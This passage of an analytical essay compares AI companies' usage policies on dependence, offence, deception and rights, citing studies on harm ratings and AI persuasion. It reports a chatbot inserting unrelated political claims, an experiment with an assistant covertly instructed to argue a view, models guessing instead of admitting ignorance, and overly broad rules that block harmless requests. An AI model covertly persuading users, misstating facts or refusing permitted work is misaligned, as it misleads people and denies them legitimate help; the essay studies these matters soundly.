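Many people say that chatbots comfort them. Singh and colleagues cite two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and one in which some Replika users said that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress. This use is rarer among teenagers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that 2.7 percent of more than 24,000 students surveyed in England used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of those who did also had help from elsewhere, but around two-thirds still wanted more.

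The trial with 183 people found no benefit for loneliness, and demand alone does not prove there is one. Comfort and dependence can also occur in the same person. One of the studies in *Irresponsible Counselors* identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more problematic use. A rule strict enough to end their dependence might also make them lonelier.

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects to such a rule. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory in 2025, it told the model not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with Claude". The listed warning signs included harmless remarks such as "talking to you helps". The essay argues that such instructions make many good conversations worse, and that Anthropic should use a separate classifier to find the few dangerous ones. A reader adds in a comment that the rule is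 hardest on people who have nobody else, because they may start to rebuild their contacts by talking to a chatbot. The objection is persuasive against the wording, but weaker against rules on what CoMPASS tests, where a user gives up human company altogether. Singh and colleagues argue that no chatbot should encourage that, whichever side is right about companionship.

A rule can discourage dependence on an AI without taking away the comfort of talking to it. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the model answers a user who prefers talking to AIs over people. It thanks the user, explains that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Character.AI chose a much blunter rule in late 2025 and banned open-ended chat for under-18s. The ban prevents dependence on the app but also takes a companion away from every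 teenager who had one.

Warnings would restrict users less than either rule, but the evidence that they work is limited. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users a browser tool that flagged flattery, claims to have feelings and other problems in a chatbot's replies. After two weeks, nearly all of them reported being more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change.

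## Offence

Under Feinberg's tests for prohibiting offensive conduct, lawmakers must consider how intense and widespread the offence is and how easily people can avoid it. They must disregard any offence to people who agreed to experience it. They must also weigh the offence against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, the conduct's value to society, and whether that person could do it somewhere less intrusive.

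His best-known example is set on a crowded bus, where a passenger on the way to an important appointment sits through one revolting scene after another. The passenger never agreed to any of it and can't easily escape, because getting off would mean paying a second fare and arriving late.

### Feinberg's tests in a private chat

An adult who asks a chatbot for an erotic story wants to read it, so there is little or no offence to weigh. Nobody else sees the story, and a user who dislikes it can close the window. For Feinberg, consent nearly settles the matter, because he followed an old legal maxim that people are not wronged by what they willingly accept. The story may also have some value to a novelist drafting a love scene or to someone who reads it for pleasure. The same reasoning applies to a horror fan who asks for gore.

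Some people are offended just by knowing that such chats take place. Feinberg took this offence seriously but thought it could not justify a criminal ban on what willing adults do in private.

The result of the tests is different when the content is uninvited. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund and it makes a sexual remark, the customer did not agree to the remark and still needs the refund. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, treated nearly all offensive content as if it were uninvited. As quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, it barred whatever would be inappropriate in a professional setting, which might include "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity". Users could still ask for profanity, since the rule covered only the "unsolicited" kind, but erotica had no similar exception.

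A company doesn't have to meet tests designed for criminal law, just as a bookshop can decline to stock erotica. The tests only show whether offence is a good reason for a rule. Offence is a weak reason to restrict a private chat between an adult and a chatbot, so a ban that covers such chats needs another justification.

### What the clauses forbid

All the clauses counted under offence are in Anthropic's and Google's policies. The table also includes related clauses counted under other kinds of harm.

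| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content | Bans sex acts, fetish content, incest and bestiality, and erotic chats | No general ban | Bans sexually explicit content | Bans sexual depictions of real people |
| Gore | Bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying it | Bans exposing minors to it | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Insults | Bans shaming, humiliating and bullying | Bans harassment and threats | Bans insulting others | No general rule |
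| Hate speech | Bans promoting "hateful behavior" | Bans hate-based violence | Bans hatred and hate speech | No general rule |

Anthropic's ban on sexual content is broader than Google's. Google gives the example of content made "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification", and it may make exceptions for education or art. Anthropic's four clauses state no exceptions. One forbids users to depict incest, so read literally, it bars a student from asking Claude to retell *Oedipus Rex*.

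Whether a text violates Anthropic's clause on gore depends on the attitude it expresses towards what it depicts. A reporter can describe a field hospital in detail, but a splatter comedy might count as trivialising violence. The clause also covers sexual violence and animal cruelty, perhaps out of concern that praising them encourages imitation.

Insults usually count as distress because they target someone, but Google's wording also covers insults that the target never sees. For example, a rude limerick about a referee is an insult even if the referee never reads it, in which case it can at most offend someone else.

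The policies differ most on hate speech. Using AI to write a pamphlet that calls an ethnic group inferior, but contains no threat and names no individual, would break Google's policy and probably Anthropic's. It would break none of the specific clauses in OpenAI's policy unless it amounted to harassment, because that policy mentions hate only as a motive for violence.

### How OpenAI changed its position on adult content

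OpenAI's policy does not mention erotica for adults, but its models still restrict it. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed a ban on "not safe for work" content among its rules, next to those on privacy and dangerous information. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI relaxed the ban in February 2025 to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, which OpenAI called a move away from "AI paternalism".

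In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, on the principle of "treat adult users like adults". The 27 October edition of the company's *Model Spec* (2025), which guides the model, did not go as far. The only type of content it prohibits in all circumstances is sexual content involving minors, but it allows erotica and gore, which it classes as "sensitive", only in specific contexts, such as medical or historical ones.

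OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotica feature to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the feature still had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. Neither OpenAI's summary of its November policy changes nor its notes on later Model Spec updates mention any change for adults.

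An adult who asks ChatGPT for an explicit scene therefore breaks no rule on sexual content, although the model may decline. A user who then tricks the model into writing the scene does break a rule, because OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards".

### Reasons other than offence

Hardly any of the reported objections to OpenAI's adult feature were about offence. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a technical problem in which models trained on data that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, which is a worry about distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature.

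Protecting minors is the best documented reason. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-estimation system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. On those figures, some 12 million minors could have reached the adult feature. OpenAI has since given teenagers stricter rules. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts their safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", and *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version without romantic language for every user OpenAI detects as under 18. This reason supports age checks more directly than a ban for everyone, but it can support a ban while the checks remain this unreliable.

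Concern for reputation is also documented, though less directly. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that investors weighed the risk to OpenAI's reputation against a modest commercial gain, and that some employees doubted the product fitted the company's mission. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In early 2025, however, it listed "maintaining OpenAI's license to operate" among the aims of its Model Spec, which openly allows for rules that protect the company's standing. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) also ban pornography from its shopping features and give user trust as one purpose of the rules.

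People often suggest that app stores and payment companies are the real cause of such bans. This is plausible, since Apple doesn't allow pornographic apps in its store, but neither The Next Web nor The Star mentions it in explaining OpenAI's decision, and Anthropic and Google don't give it as a reason in their policies. Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm" but doesn't explain what harm an erotic chat between an adult and Claude would cause.

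### Whether hate speech is only offensive

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that laws against hate speech protect people's assurance that others will treat them as equals, and that laws should not protect people from offence. In a decent society, members of a minority can go to work or take their children to school with this assurance, which Waldron regards as a public good that everyone helps to maintain. Someone who puts up a poster telling shopkeepers not to serve Muslims attacks it by telling Muslims that they can't count on equal treatment and letting other bigots know that they have company.

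On Waldron's view, the damage from hate speech doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A Muslim who isn't upset by an anti-Muslim poster still loses some assurance of equal standing, while an atheist can be furious at a sermon without losing any. If he is right, rules against hate speech protect that standing and belong under rights rather than offence.

Defenders of free expression have several answers. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, argued that a democracy may impose anti-discrimination laws on people who oppose them only if those people could first speak against the laws, so silencing bigots would weaken the claim that they must obey. Waldron replies that opponents of such laws can still state their case without vilifying anyone. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *HATE* (2018) that there is little evidence that hate speech laws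 reduce discrimination, and that officials have often used them against the minorities the laws were supposed to protect.

Both sides mainly argue about criminal law and public speech. Waldron is concerned with what people can see around them, so a racist joke that a user requests and deletes does little to weaken anyone's assurance, though the same joke posted on a thousand accounts could weaken it a lot. Dworkin's argument is also weaker against a company, because a user whom Claude refuses can still write the pamphlet themselves. It would be stronger if most people came to depend on a few models for their writing.

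Google's clause forbids both generating and distributing hateful content. Waldron's argument is a good reason to prohibit generating it for distribution, and that part of the clause fits better under rights. For text that stays in a private chat, offence is the more natural label, and Feinberg's tests give little support for a ban. The policy doesn't separate the two cases, so anyone classifying the clause has to choose one label for both.

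### How people rate harm, and where they disagree

People also disagree about how harmful a given request is. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied this disagreement in *PLURIHARMS*, whereas many safety datasets average it away. They started with the prompts in AIR-Bench and had a DeepSeek model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. From the 62,612 results, an algorithm then chose 150 prompts covering a variety of harms and values. Almost two-thirds of the 150 came from the three middle levels of harm, and only 2 percent from the two extremes.

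A hundred people recruited online each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children across borders marked the top. The participants also answered questions about their background, values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

The average ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high intended harm. One prompt that divided them, which could come from a researcher or from someone in danger, asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

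The content of a prompt predicted ratings far better than the traits of the person rating it. Ratings were higher for prompts involving harm to children, self-harm, crime, or duties related to rights and fairness, and lower for those involving psychological or social harm. Together, the features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings. This suggests that people may rate the same hate speech pamphlet as more harmful if they see it as an attack on rights than if they see it as a cause of hurt feelings, though Li and colleagues did not test that comparison.

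Personal traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings by themselves, though some of them slightly changed how much weight people gave to particular harms. People who valued authority and power more, relative to equality and kindness, were slightly more sensitive to sexual content.

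Most of the variation is unexplained, so these results don't support the simple view that each social group has its own standard of harm. Li and colleagues deliberately chose doubtful requests, so the results also can't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones. Participants rated harm, so someone who found a request disgusting but harmless had no separate way to record their disgust.

Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted people's ratings better when researchers adapted them to each person. This suggests that personal settings could be a practical alternative to a single rule on offence. An adult who dislikes gore could switch it off without affecting anyone who wants it. Personal settings make much less sense for bomb recipes, because the victims don't choose the setting.

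### Why sexual content is easier to score than hate

Safety benchmarks rank models far more consistently on adult content than on the category that combines hate, harassment and violence. This is partly because a scorer can usually recognise a sex scene from the text without knowing who asked for it or why. A short instruction can deal with most borderline cases, such as a love scene that ends before the sex or a leaflet on contraception.

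Whether a statement counts as hate depends heavily on its purpose and context. Suppose a user asks why people say that members of some ethnic group are lazy. The model explains where the stereotype came from, quotes an old newspaper that spread it, and cites evidence against it. A scorer that checks for demeaning statements about a group may label the answer unsafe because of the quotation, while one that checks whether the answer promotes hatred will label it safe. Slurs also depend on context, because members of a group may use one among themselves as a joke, and a historian may need to print one.

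Human labels don't remove the problem. If people who have experienced abuse online tend to give higher ratings, as in PluriHarms, two teams that recruit different raters may set different thresholds for offence. A scorer built on either team's labels would then reproduce that team's threshold.

A test of adult content can be scored consistently and still be a poor measure of safety. A scorer that labelled every sex scene unsafe would be consistent, but it would penalise a model for writing something that OpenAI's usage policy allows adults to request. Unless sexual content is optional, as in AILuminate, a benchmark will give a worse safety score to a model that writes adult fiction as intended.

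## Deception

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives this as the traditional definition. It excludes honest mistakes, such as a teacher misreading the calendar and giving her class the wrong exam date. Some philosophers would call this deception, but many others reserve the word for intentional acts.

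Deception requires that someone is misled, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Usage policies also prohibit failed attempts to deceive, so a phishing email violates them even if every recipient deletes it.

People can also deceive by saying true things, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Unlike someone persuading honestly, a person who palters wants the listener to believe something the speaker thinks is false. A charity can honestly quote its real results to convince donors of something it thinks is true, but it is paltering if it describes its one successful project so that donors assume the other nine worked as well.

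Manipulation overlaps with deception but is broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion but don't agree on a definition. It can work by trickery, such as making a person doubt her own judgment, or by pressure, as when a teenager openly nags his parents for a new phone. Anthropic forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions, so an app that wore its users down with open nagging might break this rule without deceiving anyone.

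### Whether being deceived is itself a harm

Deception is a method, and the harm it causes depends on the deceiver's aim. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of a group that used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating service to Indonesian men. The group pressed them to complete tasks that required large payments and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other users posed as law firms and targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Deception can also put a patient off treatment or persuade a child to meet a stranger.

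Deception sometimes has no bad consequences. A man who tells his wife that an ugly dress suits her may leave her happier than the truth would have, so on the counterfactual account he has not harmed her. Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that a lie always harms, if not a particular person, then humanity in general, because it corrupts the source of all rights. That would make every white lie harmful, which is hard to believe in cases like the dress.

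A more modest argument starts from consent. A patient who agrees to an operation after her surgeon lied about the alternatives has not really consented, even if the operation goes well, because the surgeon made the decision for her. Deceiving someone about something that matters to their decision is therefore a wrong in itself, like the harmless nap in a stranger's bed. This argument could be used to move every clause on deception to violation of rights. Keeping deception separate is practical, however, because drafters name the lie and often don't say what the victim stands to lose.

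### What the clauses forbid

Of the 173 clauses in the four policies, 32 are about deception, and 19 of those are Anthropic's. The table compares the main subjects. It also includes a few related rules that are counted under other kinds of harm or that set conditions on permitted uses.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Bans scams, phishing, false documents and deceptive products | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams" | Bans frauds and scams | Bans defrauding, scamming and forging documents |
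| Impersonation | Bans it if it misleads, but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction | Bans it | Bans it if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Bans deceptive impersonation of real people |
| Fake accounts | Bans them, along with fake reviews and fake media outlets | No separate clause | No separate clause | Bans them |
| Undisclosed AI | Bans bots that claim to be human and requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI | Bans claims that the AI holds professional credentials | Bans claims that only a human made the content, if meant to deceive | Bans "not being transparent" about the use of AI |
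| Academic dishonesty | Bans plagiarism and unauthorised AI-assisted work | Bans it | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| False health claims | Bans false or misleading health information | No separate clause | Bans misleading claims about harmful practices, if meant to deceive | No separate clause |

All four providers ban fraud, which is also illegal nearly everywhere. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* gives examples of fraud, including fake storefronts and false testimonials, for the version of ChatGPT that can act on websites. The examples are useful because an agent can set up the shop as well as write the advert.

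The rules on academic work depend on what a school allows. A student whose teacher permits AI help does not break Anthropic's clause by using Claude for an essay. Google has no academic clause, but a student who tells the teacher that a chatbot's essay is his own work would break its rule against claiming that only a human made the content.

Disclosure rules vary most. A company can meet Anthropic's rule for public chatbots with a notice at the start of each session or in the interface. Anthropic has relaxed its rules for published text. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that automatically generated content for outside readers was a high-risk use requiring human review and disclosure until November 2026, when the new policy dropped it from the high-risk list. A news site can now publish match reports written by Claude without human review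 or disclosure and still comply with the rules on high-risk uses. Putting an invented reporter's name on them to mislead readers would still break the ban on fake personas.

### Testing the intention or the text

All of Google's clauses on misleading conduct, except the one on fraud and scams, include the words "in order to deceive". This is an intent test, because each rule applies only if the user wants to create a false belief. Anthropic's clause on health uses a content test, forbidding users to create or spread false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues, whatever their intent.

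Suppose three people each ask a chatbot for the same leaflet, which says vitamin drops cure measles and children who take them don't need a doctor.

| Who asks | Anthropic's content test | Google's intent test |
|---|---|---|
| A mother who believes it and wants to help her neighbours | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule |
| A seller who knows that the drops do nothing | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
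| A teacher who wants an example of quackery for a lesson | Breaks the rule, read literally | Does not break the rule |

The content test protects readers better, since a child whose parents trust the leaflet is in equal danger whether the mother or the seller wrote it. But it also treats the teacher as an offender, and someone must decide what is false, which is difficult when doctors disagree. The intent test handles the teacher sensibly, but the company sees only the request, and a seller can always say he believes in his drops.

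Checking only for false sentences would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The seller could write that thousands of parents use the drops and that most of their children recovered from measles. Both statements might be true, since most children recover without the drops. Anthropic's clause covers this because it forbids "misleading" information as well as false information.

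OpenAI uses a different test for images and voices. It forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so whether a use breaks the rule depends on its likely effect on the audience. A joke video of a politician could break the rule even if its maker never meant to fool anyone and every word in it was accurate.

Anthropic's clause on health is broader than deception in the strict sense because the content test covers the mother's honest mistake. A sorter could reasonably move the clause to physical injury, which would change Anthropic's totals from 19 and 12 to 18 and 13.

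### Hidden sponsors and planted sources

The section on deceptive campaigns in Anthropic's November 2026 policy contains six clauses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says it already prohibited this, but in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's count for deception is therefore high partly because the company gathered old rules together and spelled them out.

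One of the six clauses forbids users to misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". For example, a landlords' association might pay a consultant to draft an article against rent control with Claude, and pay a retired judge to sign it without mentioning the fee. Even if every argument in the article were sound, readers would be misled about why the judge signed it, which matters because people give more weight to an expert who seems to have nothing to gain.

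Limiting the rule to influence on public opinion and decision-makers leaves some cases unclear. An influencer who hides that she was paid to praise a face cream is trying to influence shoppers, but it is unclear whether shoppers count as the public or as decision-makers. Anthropic's ban on fake reviews doesn't clearly apply either, since she is a real person and may like the cream.

Another clause forbids users from planting material in the sources "from which search engines or AI systems draw answers" if the material misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. Suppose a mattress company uses Claude to build twelve review sites, each with its own name and style, and all twelve recommend its mattress. When a shopper asks a chatbot for advice, it searches the web, finds twelve apparently separate reviewers who agree, and replies that reviewers favour the mattress. The shopper hasn't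 seen the sites, so they can't notice that the sites resemble one another.

The harm comes from making reviews look independent when they aren't. Agreement among twelve separate reviewers is good evidence, but twelve sites with one owner are no better evidence than a single review, and worse if the owner sells the mattress. The clause applies even if every review is true. It also allows honest marketing, so the company can write a clear page under its own name in the hope that chatbots will quote it.

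It is debatable whether anyone can deceive a chatbot, since deception requires a victim with beliefs. The clause avoids this question by forbidding the manipulation of sources, and the shopper ends up with a false belief either way. Two more of the six clauses cover suppliers by forbidding users to build tools for deceptive campaigns or sell such campaigns as a service. A programmer who writes software for running fake accounts therefore breaks the policy before anyone uses the software.

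### When the model's own statement is false

All these clauses concern deception by users. If a chatbot invents a court case and a user relies on it, the result for the user is the same as if someone had lied, but nobody has broken a usage policy. The invention also falls outside the traditional definition of deception unless the model intended to mislead, and whether models have intentions is disputed.

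A few related rules put the duty on the AI companies' customers. OpenAI forbids businesses to state or imply that their AI holds professional credentials. Anthropic makes the qualified person who reviews legal, medical or financial advice "responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what the client receives. Neither rule protects people who ask the chatbot directly.

False statements by models can still be measured. The AA-Omniscience test, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. This rate varies widely among leading models, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing.

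The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. For example, a model that knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses on six of the other ten has a rate of 60 percent and makes six false statements. A model that knows only 40 of the answers and guesses on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of 20 percent but makes twice as many false statements. To judge how far to trust a model's confident answers, a user needs both the guessing rate and the share of questions the model gets right.

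### Persuasion against human experts

A model can also change what people believe by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again.

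Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. A model's average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the model also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

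Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned the models to tell more lies. They are still worrying because they suggest that listeners can't be relied on to catch falsehoods and that accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model.

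In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21 pence more. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion studies again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations from either the canvassers or Claude.

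### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. A chatbot might instead insert arguments into ordinary help, as Grok appeared to do in May 2025, when it added claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to chats about baseball and sinus treatments. The users had not broken any rules, and no usage policy covers a provider that steers its own chatbot.

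Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such steering on 3,160 registered voters from three US states. The voters first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue against the voter's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

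| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert version raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity only partly explains the covert version's smaller effect. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is also a weak argument, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation,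 compared with 212 in the open one.

People who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

The result is reassuring about a brief hidden instruction on one policy, but it is less informative about a provider determined to persuade users, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. But the covert effect was probably larger than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should move easily. They did not test planted sources, which they think could have a larger effect.

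The two studies are compatible. A model can be more persuasive than a champion debater and still change few minds if people mostly ask it about recipes and spreadsheets. The danger grows as more people ask it about politics, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

### Where a refusal test works

A refusal test works well for a request to write an advert that lures men to a fake dating service and then demands payments. The forbidden purpose is clear from the prompt, the model should decline, and a scorer needs to read only one exchange. This may partly explain why benchmarks give relatively similar results on which models handle fraud safely.

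The same test works badly when deception is spread over many requests. A request for one favourable mattress review looks like ordinary copywriting. Someone can detect the deception only by finding the other eleven sites or learning who paid for them. So a company has to look for patterns across requests and accounts.

A refusal test doesn't measure whether a model's statements are true. For example, a question about a drug's side effects is acceptable, and a scorer needs to know the correct answer to judge the reply. If the model doesn't know the answer, it should say so, but a crude over-refusal test might count that honest reply as a failure to help.

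Testing persuasion requires human participants as well as prompts, because researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after a conversation and compare them with those of people who had a different one. In the eight-week experiment, almost any scorer would have judged a reply about household budgets that mentioned basic income in passing to be harmless. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could instead send a chatbot the same prompts at intervals and check whether its answers become more political. This would be much cheaper than an experiment and could reveal that the answers had begun to favor one side, but it would not show whether anyone believed them.

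## Violations of rights

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to build a file on a woman who lives across the street. He gives the chatbot her social media posts, her times from a running app and the photos from an estate agent's old listing. It works out when she leaves the house, which school her daughter attends and that she is probably pregnant. He reads the file, tells nobody and deletes it, and she never finds out.

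She has suffered no injury, distress or loss of money, so on the counterfactual account of harm she is no worse off. He has still wronged her, because she had the right to decide whether a neighbour should know she is pregnant. A rule should apply before he misuses the file, because people can't complain about a file they don't know exists, and by the time a stalker turns up at the school a complaint is too late. The file wrongs her even if every fact in it was public, because she shared her running times with other runners but never agreed to a timetable of when her house is empty.

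The man's file breaks Anthropic's policy, which bans tracking a person's online activities without consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data". Its clause on compiling profiles for sale or disclosure is narrower and applies only when the profile furthers another prohibited use. OpenAI forbids users to profile people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation. That rule covers the pregnancy but perhaps not the running times.

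### Which rights the clauses protect

Of the 173 clauses in the four policies, 50 count under rights. The table divides them by the right at stake.

| Right (own count) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual autonomy, including children's protection from abuse | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Privacy and freedom from surveillance | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Fair process and qualified advice | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
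| Intellectual and other property | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Control over who acts on one's behalf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of one's likeness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal treatment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All rights clauses | 22 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 50 |

Sexual autonomy and privacy account for 36 of the 50 clauses. Of the 19 on sexual autonomy, 13 are about children, five are about sexual images or abuse of adults, and one, from Anthropic, is about human trafficking and prostitution. The number on children is high because Anthropic and OpenAI list abusive images, grooming, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and sexual roleplay separately. Anthropic's clause on non-consensual intimate imagery also covers threats to share an image and "tools designed to produce it", so asking Claude for the code of an undressing app breaks the rule even before anyone has made an image with it.

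OpenAI's ban on confusing uses of a person's face or voice without consent is the only clause mainly about likeness, apart from those on sexual content. An advertiser who imitates an actor's voice and clearly labels it as AI might comply, even though the actor loses a fee and has no say. SpaceXSI prohibits violating a person's "right to publicity", the legal right to control commercial use of one's name and image, so the labelled advert could still break its policy.

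Equal treatment also has a single clause, in Anthropic's policy, which forbids discriminatory practices based on protected attributes. Its examples include caste and disability but not age, though the list is open. OpenAI's policy has only a general sentence against interfering with people's human rights. AIR-Bench, by contrast, has 60 categories on discrimination.

The clauses on intellectual property defer to the law on what counts as infringement. Google names infringement in the same clause as privacy, and the table counts it under privacy. OpenAI puts it in a clause on hacking and damage to property, which the table counts in the remainder. All of these rules bind users, so they don't help a novelist who objects that a company trained its model on her books.

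### Wording from the EU's AI Act

The first eight bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. Two cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The other six cover using AI to watch, sort or judge people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rules on the same subjects.

| Practice | Article 5 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to unjustified bad treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Bans classifying people by social behaviour, traits or biometric data, whatever follows | Bans scoring trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent" |
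| Crime prediction | Bans it if based solely on profiling or personality | Same ban, in nearly the same words | Bans predictive policing and any decision in criminal justice |
| Facial recognition databases | Bans building them by untargeted scraping | Bans them without "data subject consent" | Bans collecting biometric data without permission |
| Inferring emotions | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same ban, same exception | Bans it everywhere, same exception |
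| Sorting people by biometric data | Bans inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Bans "inferring sensitive attributes" | Same list, in the same order |
| Live biometric identification in public | Bans it for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for missing people | Bans it for everyone | Bans tracking people by their biometrics without consent |

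Some of this wording is too close to the Act's to be a coincidence. Anthropic repeats the Act's list of sensitive characteristics item by item, and "data subject" is a term from European data protection law that few American drafters would choose on their own.

Where the companies' policies differ from the Act, they are mostly stricter. OpenAI's clause on live identification leaves out the Act's exceptions for police, perhaps because a software company can't easily check whether a police force has the authorisation the Act requires. OpenAI can still approve exceptions to some of its restrictions for particular partners. Anthropic's rule on social scoring is looser than the Act in one respect. Read literally, it allows a landlord to score tenants who consent, while the Act would ban the score if it led to unjustified treatment, even with their consent.

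OpenAI connects its usage policies to the Act in *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, which lists the eight original practices and tells customers not to use its services for any of them. The policies' changelog records an update on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 took effect, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The entry doesn't name the Act, so the timing only suggests a connection.

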